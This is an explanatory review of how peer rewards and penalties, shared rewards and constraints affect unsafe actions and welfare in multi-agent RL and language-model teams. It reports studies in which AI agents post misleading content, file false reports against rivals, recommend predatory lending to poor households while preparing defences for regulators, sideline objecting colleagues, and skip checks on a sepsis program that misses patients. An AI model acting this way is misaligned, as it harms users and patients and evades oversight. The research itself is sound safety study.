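# Peer rewards and penalties for unsafe actions in multi-agent systems, and their effect on population welfare

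## What are unsafe actions, peer incentives and population welfare?

Peer incentives are rewards and penalties that agents in a shared environment give one another, usually by giving up some of their own payoff. Biologists and economists have long studied them as one explanation of how people cooperate when cheating would benefit them individually. Computer scientists now study them as a way to deter unsafe actions in groups of artificial agents. An unsafe action benefits the agent that takes it, at least at first, but lowers the population's expected payoff.

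The subject has become practical because companies now run many AI agents at once. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) gives the example of the software company Cursor, where hundreds of coding agents worked on a single web browser for close to a week. Other agents serve rival owners. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes marketing agents that post misleading content to compete for attention on social media.

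### Agents, rewards and learning

An agent observes an environment, acts, and observes what follows. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each situation, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected total. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

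$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $R$ is the reward. Learning proceeds by trial and error: the agent acts, collects rewards, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Many algorithms also multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size.

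With several agents this becomes a Markov game. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. Each player sees part of the state and picks an action, all the actions together determine how the state changes, and each player receives its own reward, which can depend on everyone's actions. In individual learning, an agent learns only from the consequences of its own actions, with no reward or penalty from the others.

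Much of the theory is evolutionary game theory, which uses simpler agents that carry a fixed strategy and occasionally copy another agent's. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) has a player with payoff $f_A$ copy a player with payoff $f_B$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta(f_A - f_B)})$, so successful strategies tend to spread. The parameter β sets how much payoff differences matter. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 1/2 whatever the payoffs.

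A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages or using tools. Its behaviour depends on its earlier training and its prompt as well as any feedback in the game, so it may not respond to incentives as a reinforcement learner would.

### Harm that returns late and harm that falls on others

Some unsafe actions hurt the agent that took them, but only later. In the foraging game of Köster and colleagues, agents on a grid eat berries of 24 colours for 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, each further berry starts to yield only 1 point. The loss on two such berries outweighs what the poisonous one was worth. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries and has to work out which one lowered its payoff, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. The berries grow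 back quickly, so the agents barely compete, and the population's total falls mainly because the eater's own payoff falls.

Other unsafe actions leave the actor permanently better off but hurt somebody else. Economists call this harm an externality because it never enters the actor's own payoff. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent travelling along a line chooses among a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slow action that pollutes moderately, and a detour that lowers its own reward but reduces the accumulated pollution. When the agent learned only from its own rewards, it settled on an inefficient outcome. A simple subsidy led it to reduce pollution and raised welfare significantly.

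A forager with enough experience should eventually give up the poisonous berry, because it is better off without it. Better learning would not stop the polluter, which would only find the profitable route sooner. A penalty from a peer therefore gives the forager early warning of a loss it would suffer anyway, but imposes a loss on the polluter that it would not otherwise face.

Many cases mix the two. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated fishery, agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and overfishing shrinks the stock for everyone, including the agent that overfished.

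### Two senses of "cooperative"

Researchers call agents "cooperative" if they share one team reward, but also if they are self-interested and would gain from cooperating. The two settings differ in who has a reason to object to an unsafe action.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a setting common-interest when the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, as when two agents can win a prize only as a team, rather than each wanting it for itself. Such agents can still fail through miscoordination, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. Hammond and colleagues expect these settings mostly where a single owner deploys several agents on one task. They call a setting mixed-motive when the agents' objectives overlap but differ. The typical failure in these settings is conflict, a term they use broadly enough to include the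 depletion of a shared resource.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting that, as defined in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), meets three conditions: the group does better when an agent cooperates than when it defects, each agent may do better for itself by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Giving all agents a common reward aligns their incentives in a dilemma, but it also creates problems. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, compares common with individual rewards, and its analysis points to two difficulties with a common one. Agents can no longer easily tell which of their actions earned the reward, and an agent can free-ride on the others' efforts.

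Sharing a reward also doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala study a team that earns a shared reward for every task it finishes, safe or not. If one agent reports an unsafe task and so halts it, the whole team loses the reward, including the reporter. The unsafe task harms no one on the team, so no agent has a selfish reason to report it.

Casheekar and Tangirala's experiments are the main evidence on peers in the team-reward setting. In most other work, each agent has its own reward. Examples include the foragers of Köster and colleagues, the imitating players of Han and colleagues, and the learning agents in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* by Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026). *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and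 Positive Incentives* (2020) also gives each player its own reward. It models a technology race in which players choose between safe and unsafe development, and some punish or reward the others. Ye and Steinhardt's language-model agents are closest to open competition, because the total reward is bounded and one agent gains at the expense of others.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) combines individual and team reward. An agent can either answer its own question for 0.35 points or lose 0.10 points to make a query that uncovers a hazard in its partner's task, so the query leaves it 0.45 points worse off before any team reward. In a version with scripted partners, the resulting team success is worth 1 point, so the query benefits the pair, but the agent gains only if its share of that point exceeds 45%. Malenfant varied the deduction for the query and the agent's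 share, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the two choices almost exactly where this arithmetic predicts. Anthropic's Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lost it points. Some language-model agents therefore do not act on their private payoff even when they have computed it correctly.

### A two-player example

Han and colleagues use a simple game in which two players each choose once between a safe and an unsafe action. Each cell of the payoff table shows the actor's payoff, then the partner's.

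| | Partner acts safely | Partner acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor acts safely** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Actor acts unsafely** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the standard notation, each agent's payoff is R = 1 when both act safely and P = 0 when both act unsafely. When only one acts unsafely, that agent receives T = 2 and the other receives S = −1. Because T > R > P > S, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann and colleagues interpret T > R as greed and P > S as fear.

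If the partner acts safely, the actor gets 1 from the safe action and 2 from the unsafe one. If the partner acts unsafely, the actor gets −1 from the safe action and 0 from the unsafe one. Either way, acting unsafely raises the actor's payoff by 1. It lowers the partner's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1 if the partner acts safely and from 2 to 0 if the partner acts unsafely. The pair's total is 2 when both act safely, 1 when one acts unsafely, and 0 when both do.

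A safe player gives up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 2. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyses this structure as the Donation Game, with a general cost and benefit. The game has no delayed effects, so an unsafe action harms only others. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs has no reason to choose the safe action in a single round, and Altmann and colleagues note that independent learners in social dilemmas often end up in mutual defection.

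### Incentives from peers and from institutions

Peers can change these numbers. In peer punishment, an agent pays a cost ε to lower another agent's payoff by δ. In peer reward, it pays ε to raise the other's payoff by δ. (The word "reward" does double duty in this literature: a peer reward comes from another agent, while the reward in a reinforcement learner's objective normally comes from the environment.)

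If ε = 1 and δ = 3, a player that acts unsafely against a punisher ends with 2 − 3 = −1, whereas acting safely would have earned it 1. The punisher ends with −1 − 1 = −2. Whether punishment deters unsafe actions across a population depends on how many players punish and who bears the loss from punishing.

Yang and colleagues' Escape Room game illustrates a peer reward. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by walking through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever, which loses the puller 1 point. Without an added incentive, neither agent has a reason to pull. If one agent offers the other 2 points for pulling, the puller gains 1 point overall, and the giver gains 8 after giving away 2.

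When peers enforce safety, an agent can gain by acting safely and leaving the punishing to others, which is known as second-order free-riding. In the two-player example, a safe player that never punishes gets −1 against an unsafe partner, while a punisher gets −2. Agents can also punish those who behaved well, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents did something close to this when they filed false reports to get competitors removed. A norm is a shared classification of actions as punishable or not, backed by agents who enforce it, and it can give punishers a common target. In the foraging game of Köster and colleagues, the environment supplies the classification by making an agent that has eaten a forbidden berry appear in a different colour to the others, who decide whether to penalise it.

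An institutional incentive comes from a central body that is not itself a player. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, point out that, in an evolutionary model, such a body therefore always acts and no rival strategy can displace it. Peers who give up some of their own payoff to enforce, however, can fall behind and die out, which ends their enforcement.

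### Population welfare

Population welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs after deducting every cost of giving and receiving incentives, including the spending of any institution that provides them. Welfare and the number of unsafe actions can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the two-player game is played 100 times, with one player acting unsafely in 40 games and both acting safely in the other 60. Welfare is 40 × 1 + 60 × 2 = 160. Now suppose every safe player punishes unsafe actions, with ε = 1 and δ = 3 as before, and this halves the number of unsafe actions to 20. Each game with an unsafe action is now worth 1 − 1 − 3 = −3 to the pair, so welfare falls by more than a third, to 20 × (−3) + 80 × 2 = 100. Welfare would exceed 160 only if punishment reduced unsafe actions below 8. With no unsafe actions, it would reach 200, because in this game the threat of punishment doesn't lower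 welfare unless someone carries it out.

Peer reward can mislead in the opposite direction, by raising total welfare without making anyone safer. If two safe players reward each other, again with ε = 1 and δ = 3, each pays 1 and receives 3, and the pair's total rises from 2 to 6. The gain comes entirely from the assumption that a gift worth 3 costs only 1 to give. In the Escape Room, a gift costs exactly what it delivers, so payments cancel out of the sum and welfare can rise only if somebody behaves differently. Han and colleagues find that peer punishment usually produces more cooperation and peer reward more welfare, but the welfare result may partly depend on the assumption that gifts are worth more than they cost.

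The same calculation applies to institutions. In the Donation Game analysis by Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, an institution that spends θ on rewarding a cooperator raises that player's payoff by aθ, where a is the efficiency of the reward. The direct change in welfare is (a − 1)θ, which is zero when a = 1. A penalty costs the institution θ and reduces the defector's payoff by âθ, where â is the efficiency of punishment. Its direct effect is therefore a welfare loss of (1 + â)θ, and it can raise welfare only by changing behaviour.

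Studies differ in what they count as welfare. Altmann and colleagues define it as the undiscounted total of rewards from the environment, before agents exchange incentives, so a high score does not by itself show that the benefits of the incentives outweighed the losses they caused. In the foraging game, the scores include those losses. An agent that hits a marked transgressor loses 20 points and gains 35, while the transgressor loses 35, so the group loses 20 overall.

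The agents' total payoff leaves out some harm. When a marketing agent wins votes with a misleading post, much of the reward moves from one agent to another, and the total excludes any losses to the users whom the post misled. In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, an unsafe task even raises the team's reward. Calling these actions unsafe means counting harm to people outside the group of agents.

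## How much safety can an agent learn on its own?

Individual learning works best when an unsafe action soon lowers the reward of the agent that took it. Suppose a warehouse robot gains 1 point each time it cuts a corner but loses 5 points whenever it hits a shelf, which happens on half its attempts. It loses an average of 1.5 points per attempt, and each loss comes straight after the choice that caused it. A robot that learns by trial and error will soon give up the shortcut. A penalty from another robot would only add to a loss that already deters it, and the other robot would have to give up some of its own reward to impose it.

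### Harm that arrives late

Delay makes the same lesson harder to learn by creating the credit-assignment problem. Pignatelli and Ferret (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that feedback in most decision problems is noisy and late, with little information about causes.

A common shortcut is to give recent actions more credit for an outcome. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that this assumes actions closer in time to an outcome are more relevant to it, which is wrong when an action has delayed effects. If credit shrinks by 10% per step, an unsafe action taken 20 steps before a loss gets only about 12% of the blame assigned to a harmless action taken just before it.

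Designers can reward or penalize an action immediately, a technique called reward shaping, but too much of it can divert the agent from its task. More experience also helps the agent identify the unsafe action, because that action regularly precedes the loss, while harmless actions precede it only by chance. However, the agent has to cause the harm many times to gain that experience. An earlier signal from peers might help, for example with the poisonous berries in the foraging game of Köster and colleagues.

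### Harm that falls on others

Better credit assignment would not stop the polluter in the previous section, because somebody else bears the loss. The best case for individual learning comes from repeated games, where a partner can retaliate in later rounds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to maximise their own payoff in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that based each move on the previous round. Agents had to infer from the play what kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate, even when trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When they trained only against each other, or knew from the start whom they faced, they ended up in mutual defection.

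Weis and colleagues explain in three steps how agents can learn to cooperate. First, an agent that meets many different partners learns to adapt to each one during a game. Second, a learner trained against a frozen copy of this agent learns to exploit its flexibility by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. Third, when two such exploiters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the habit. No agent gives up reward to impose a separate penalty, but a partner that changes its play in response to defection has a similar effect. This works only if the two meet again, and the experiment covers only a two-player game with two actions.

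Language models trained in repeated games have done worse. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. In one game, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins each round. A coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the players can exchange messages before each claims a share. If both claim everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points each. If all the coins always go to the player who values them more, and each player is in that position half the time, they average 50. The trained models truthfully told each other who valued the coins more, but each still claimed all ten.

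These models had trained against copies of themselves. Adding earlier copies as opponents did not stop the greed, so the wide range of strategies that Weis and colleagues used may have mattered. But the two studies also used different games and models, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

### Limits on expected harm

Designers can instead build concern for others into the agent. In constrained reinforcement learning, they define a cost $c$ for harmful events and set a limit $d$ on its expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem, which for one kind of harm is

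$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the agent's expected discounted reward. Many algorithms solve this by putting a price λ on harm, so that the agent learns from $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$. The price rises while expected harm is above the limit and falls, to zero if necessary, while it is below.

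In the two-player game of the previous section, an unsafe action gains the actor 1 point and loses the partner 2. Suppose the designers allow an average of 0.1 unsafe actions per game. The agent's best permitted policy is then to act unsafely in 10% of games, and the penalty for each unsafe action settles at 1, the same as the actor's gain. The partner's loss does not affect either number. The agent therefore acts unsafely as often as it is allowed to, although the pair would be better off if it never did.

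An average limit can also permit a rare disaster. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with limits that apply at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm, where a single breach can damage the hardware. Such limits are hard for agents to learn, so engineers often add a filter that blocks the forbidden action. With either kind of limit, the designers must know beforehand which events are harmful and how much harm to tolerate. The algorithm can work out how large the penalty should be, but it doesn't account for any harm the designers left out.

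With several agents, the limit can apply to each agent or to the whole team. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) compared the two in groups of six to ten simulated rovers. The rovers shared a reward for observing points of interest, each of which needed three or four rovers at once, and the limits applied to collisions. Each individual limit was an equal share of the team limit. Under either kind of limit, the rovers earned about as much reward as unconstrained rovers, with roughly half as many collisions. As the number of rovers grew, the team limit led to higher task reward than the individual limits. In two games against a learning opponent, keep-away and predator–prey, the two performed about equally well.

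The rover agents may have performed better under the team limit because they had more information, rather than because they pooled the allowance. During training, agents under the team limit estimated the cost of their actions from everyone's information, while agents under individual limits used only local information. The extra information also becomes harder to process as the team grows.

Limits can also make agents too cautious. In the games with an opponent, agents trained with an existing constrained method sometimes failed the task because they stood still to avoid collisions. Aydeniz and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations.

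### Adding other agents' rewards

A limit treats harm as something to ration. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' welfare to the agent's own objective. When the agents act at the same time, agent 1 learns from the reward

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight on agent $i$. Agent 1 may not know agent $i$'s reward function, so it averages over the possible ones $r_j^{(i)}$, weighted by their probabilities $P(r_{ij})$.

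Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a grid world where two agents each need to build a box in a factory that has only one key. They set the first agent's weight on itself to 1 and varied its weight on the second agent.

| Weight on second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
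| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent puts almost no weight on the second agent's points, it leaves with the key. It would lose 1 point by returning the key, and the second agent would be 90 points better off, so any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second and leaves the total unchanged. Similarly, a player in the two-player game would need a weight above 1/2 to act safely, because it gives up 1 point for its partner to gain 2.

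With this method, an agent doesn't need a list of harmful events, but it does need to know what other agents want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has probabilities for the others' reward functions, and don't say how it would get them. They also assume that the others follow fixed policies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when others learn to take advantage of a considerate agent.

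The weights are also hard to choose, partly because different agents' rewards may be on different scales. In one illustration, an agent puts a weight of 10 on a neighbour who hates people walking through the garden. The agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

### Sharing one reward

A shared team reward goes further by giving every agent's payoff equal weight in every agent's objective, so harm to a teammate lowers the actor's own reward. When Piche and colleagues trained their models on the sum of both players' rewards, the average score in Trust-and-Split rose from 27.5 to 49.9 points per player, almost the maximum. But when these cooperative agents met greedy ones, they earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6. They had learned to give up coins to a partner that valued the coins more, even if the partner never did the same.

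Sharing rewards also makes it harder to tell which agent caused an outcome, as *SocialJax* noted. If ten agents make independent and equally variable contributions to the team's total, any one agent's actions account for only a tenth of the variation in its reward, and the rest is noise. A harmful action may coincide with a good result from the other nine, so the agent needs more experience to learn that the action was harmful.

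With a team reward, the designers don't have to name the harm in advance, but they must be able to measure the reward of everyone the harm affects. A loss to someone outside the team remains an externality. A team reward can also give agents a reason to keep quiet about a teammate's unsafe work.

Piche and colleagues had some success with Advantage Alignment, a training method that reinforces actions that also help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. The trained agents averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy opponents, by 26.2 to 30.0. However, two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and the method needs information about the partner's rewards during training. It also protects an agent by teaching it to stop cooperating with a greedy partner, so safety no longer depends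 only on the agent's own restraint.

### From one language model to a team

Developers use alignment training to build concern for others into language models, teaching them to follow standards such as refusing harmful requests. They mostly test models one at a time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that aligned individuals can still form harmful groups. Two sets of experiments have measured how much safety declines when copies of one model work as a team.

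Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten involved writing a business proposal in a situation where US federal agencies had previously penalised companies, and the other two involved writing software. A language model graded the proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models.

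With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams. The teams' proposals did better on business goals.

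One task came from a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often poor households that extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products. A team of agents recommended targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

Shen and colleagues suggest two causes, based on their reading of the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and agents doing financial projections or web searches did not consider the ethics of the whole task. Other agents did object, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them.

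In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the causes more closely, using five Claude models and teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending at most $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible because treatment cost $4,000. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender, which scored higher for safety the less misinformation it recommended, although misinformation attracted the most views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent using the same model.

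| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, and testing it alone would not have predicted either result.

On the sepsis task, much of the gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4, a reduction of 84%. On the news task, the same calculation explained only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them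 at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

### Better training and clearer responsibility

Better training of the individual model can sometimes close the gap. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit, now on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the business proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a sepsis task. On their news task, the newer model raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, by 0.213, so the deficit stayed at 0.142. They found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, but the single agents of one, GPT-4.1, already scored poorly. The improvement on sepsis may not last, since Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps in the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though with a different team design.

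Instructions also help if they ensure that the team knows the overall safety goal and has the authority to act on it. In the most reliable arrangement that Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and made one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. Across the five models, this raised the sepsis score 32 points above that of an ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. On the news task, it recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that teams had lost.

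On the sepsis task, the lead made teams more likely to test and repair the program, while the document seems to have made individual agents more cautious. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap on that task.

Having agents check one another's work did not reliably improve safety, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. One reason may be that agents defer to one another. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents judged simulated credit applications in turn. The larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams could send work back, but their decisions did not change any agent's payoff.

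## Can penalties from peers teach what individual learning misses?

Agents that can lower one another's payoffs can sometimes learn to avoid an unsafe action that none of them would learn to avoid alone. The most direct evidence comes from the foraging game, in which Köster and colleagues compared populations that differed only in which berries were taboo. They first described the experiment in 2020, and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) added tests of what individual agents had learned.

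### One game, three sets of rules

Each population had 12 learning agents with separate neural networks. For each 1,000-step episode, the program placed eight randomly chosen agents on a small grid. Each agent saw the area around it as coloured pixels and could move, turn or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent. The agents had no built-in information about berries or rules, and each learned only from its own rewards.

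As before, the poison cut the value of each berry from 4 points to 1, starting 100 steps after an agent ate the poisonous type. No agent could see which agents were poisoned.

Some populations had no taboo. Others had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the rest had that taboo plus one on a harmless berry. An agent that ate a taboo berry carried a mark that the others could see but it could not. The mark determined whether it paid to fire the beam:

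| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that takes the hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The mark disappeared after a hit. Köster and colleagues call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule". The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, where Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use it for rules, such as dress codes, where one agent's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else.

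### Enforcement came before compliance

Populations without a taboo did not learn to avoid the poison. The time their agents spent poisoned did not decline over roughly a billion steps of training.

The poison was still worth avoiding, even for an agent that discounts the future. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, the first loss of 3 points, 100 steps after eating, counts for about 1.1 points when the agent eats the berry. If the agent eats a berry every ten steps, the discounted losses total about 11.5 points, more than the 4 points it gets for the poisonous berry. The agents therefore failed because they could not trace the loss to its cause, not because discounting had made the loss negligible.

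A hit from the beam is much easier to trace to the taboo berry, because it takes away 35 points at once and can come within a few steps of eating the berry. Even if only one taboo berry in eight led to a hit, the average loss of 4.4 points per berry would outweigh the 4 points gained.

In the populations with taboos, agents first stopped hitting unmarked targets, which only lost them points. They then hit marked agents more often as they learned to recognise and chase them. Agents began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits declined too because fewer agents carried a mark. Compliance had to come last because an agent gains nothing from obeying a taboo until others enforce it reliably, unless it has already learned for itself which berries are poisonous.

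Adding the second taboo sped up this process. At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries and were hit more often, as expected with twice as many forbidden berries. But their violations then fell faster and ended lower than in populations with one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned.

The effect on collective return, which is the group's total reward after the costs of punishment, was less consistent. After the initial learning, populations with one or two taboos earned more than those with none. To compare one taboo with two, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. Populations with two taboos earned significantly more than those with one in three periods in the middle of training, but the advantage did not last. Two of these three differences remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

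The 2022 paper does not independently confirm this result. Its three test statistics are identical to those from 2020, so both papers appear to analyse the same runs, although they number the periods differently. The 2022 abstract says that the second taboo improves overall returns but does not mention that the gain was temporary. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the 2022 paper, was more cautious and described the costs of silly rules as "a strong counterweight" to their usefulness in the real world.

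### Why a pointless rule helped

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice at punishing. Punishing takes the same skills whichever berry the target ate, since an agent must notice a marked agent, chase it and aim, whereas complying requires learning to recognise each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo produces more marked agents to practise on, so the group becomes good at punishing sooner. Agents that eat the poisonous berry are then punished more quickly and reliably, which makes that taboo easier to learn. This effect would not appear in a model where punishing is a single move that every player can already make.

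In 2022, Köster and colleagues looked for evidence of this mechanism by comparing populations under the same rules. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could easily have arisen by chance. This may be partly because all of these populations punished a lot early on, leaving less variation to compare.

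The researchers also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single object, either a berry or a marked agent, and measured how soon the agent ate or hit it. The agents did not learn during these tests. Those trained with two taboos were quicker to hit a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The tests confirm that the agents had acquired both habits, but they do not show that one led to the other. Giving agents extra marked targets without adding a second taboo would test the role of practice more directly.

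A second taboo also seems to have made punishment more accurate. In the 2020 results, some populations with one taboo learned to hit only marked agents but later went back to hitting unmarked ones, which did not happen in populations with two taboos.

The size of the benefit changed when Köster and colleagues varied the number of players (6 to 10), the number of berry types (16 to 28), and the delay (50 to 150 steps). The second taboo tended to help more in larger groups, where agents see more violations and travel less far to punish them, and when extra berry types or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. But none of these trends was steady, and the benefit was largest with the original eight players.

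Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier proposed that silly rules help by providing information. In their model, 100 agents repeatedly decide whether to stay in a group. Under an important rule, a potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. A silly rule gives the victim nothing, but it lets members see, without risking a loss, who punishes violations.

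Silly rules helped groups survive when 60% of members were punishers but members were unsure of that share. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived the simulated period, with an average of 50 members. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived lost most of their members.

When members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules only reduced payoffs. For example, a punisher might lose 0.02 points per interaction by signaling that it will punish. With nine silly interactions for every important one, it loses 0.2 points per important interaction. Its average gain is only 0.1 points because it is the potential victim half the time, so it would do better to leave.

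Both explanations imply that the benefit should fade, either because members already know who punishes or because agents have already learned to punish well. The gain in the foraging game was temporary, which fits this pattern.

### What the penalties cost the group

The group loses 3 points each time a poisoned agent eats a berry. A correct punishment lowers the group's score by 20 points, so it must prevent about seven of these losses to make up for its own. A mistaken punishment lowers the score by 55 points, as much as about 18 berries eaten by poisoned agents. A few relapses into punishing unmarked agents can therefore cancel out the gains from a lot of successful deterrence.

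Punishment can make up for the points it takes away only by changing what agents eat later, because it does not cure the poison. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps and the poison lasts until the episode ends. If the agent eats the poisonous berry at step 100, the poison takes effect at step 200 and reduces the value of about 80 berries, for a loss of 240 points. Preventing that one mistake would offset the points lost to 12 correct punishments or 4 mistaken ones.

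Other punishments don't directly prevent any loss. An agent that eats the poisonous berry in the last 100 steps of an episode suffers no loss before the game restarts, but a hit still lowers the group's score by 20 points. Every hit for eating the harmless taboo berry also lowers the score by 20 points without preventing a loss. These hits are worthwhile only if they help agents learn to punish, or to avoid the poison, in later episodes.

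This helps explain why the second taboo raised collective return only in the middle of training. Early on, the extra punishments lowered returns. Later, agents gained more from avoiding the poison better than they lost to the extra punishments, until the populations with one taboo had learned enough to catch up. Köster and colleagues suggest that better avoidance did not keep returns higher because enforcing a useless rule continues to reduce them, and because some agents may have avoided poison by moving more slowly, which also meant eating less.

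### What the experimenters supplied

The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so everyone would gain from obeying the taboo even if no one punished violations. Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, the taboo would not count as an important rule, because obeying it does not directly benefit anyone else. The experiment is evidence about delayed harm, but it does not test externalities such as pollution.

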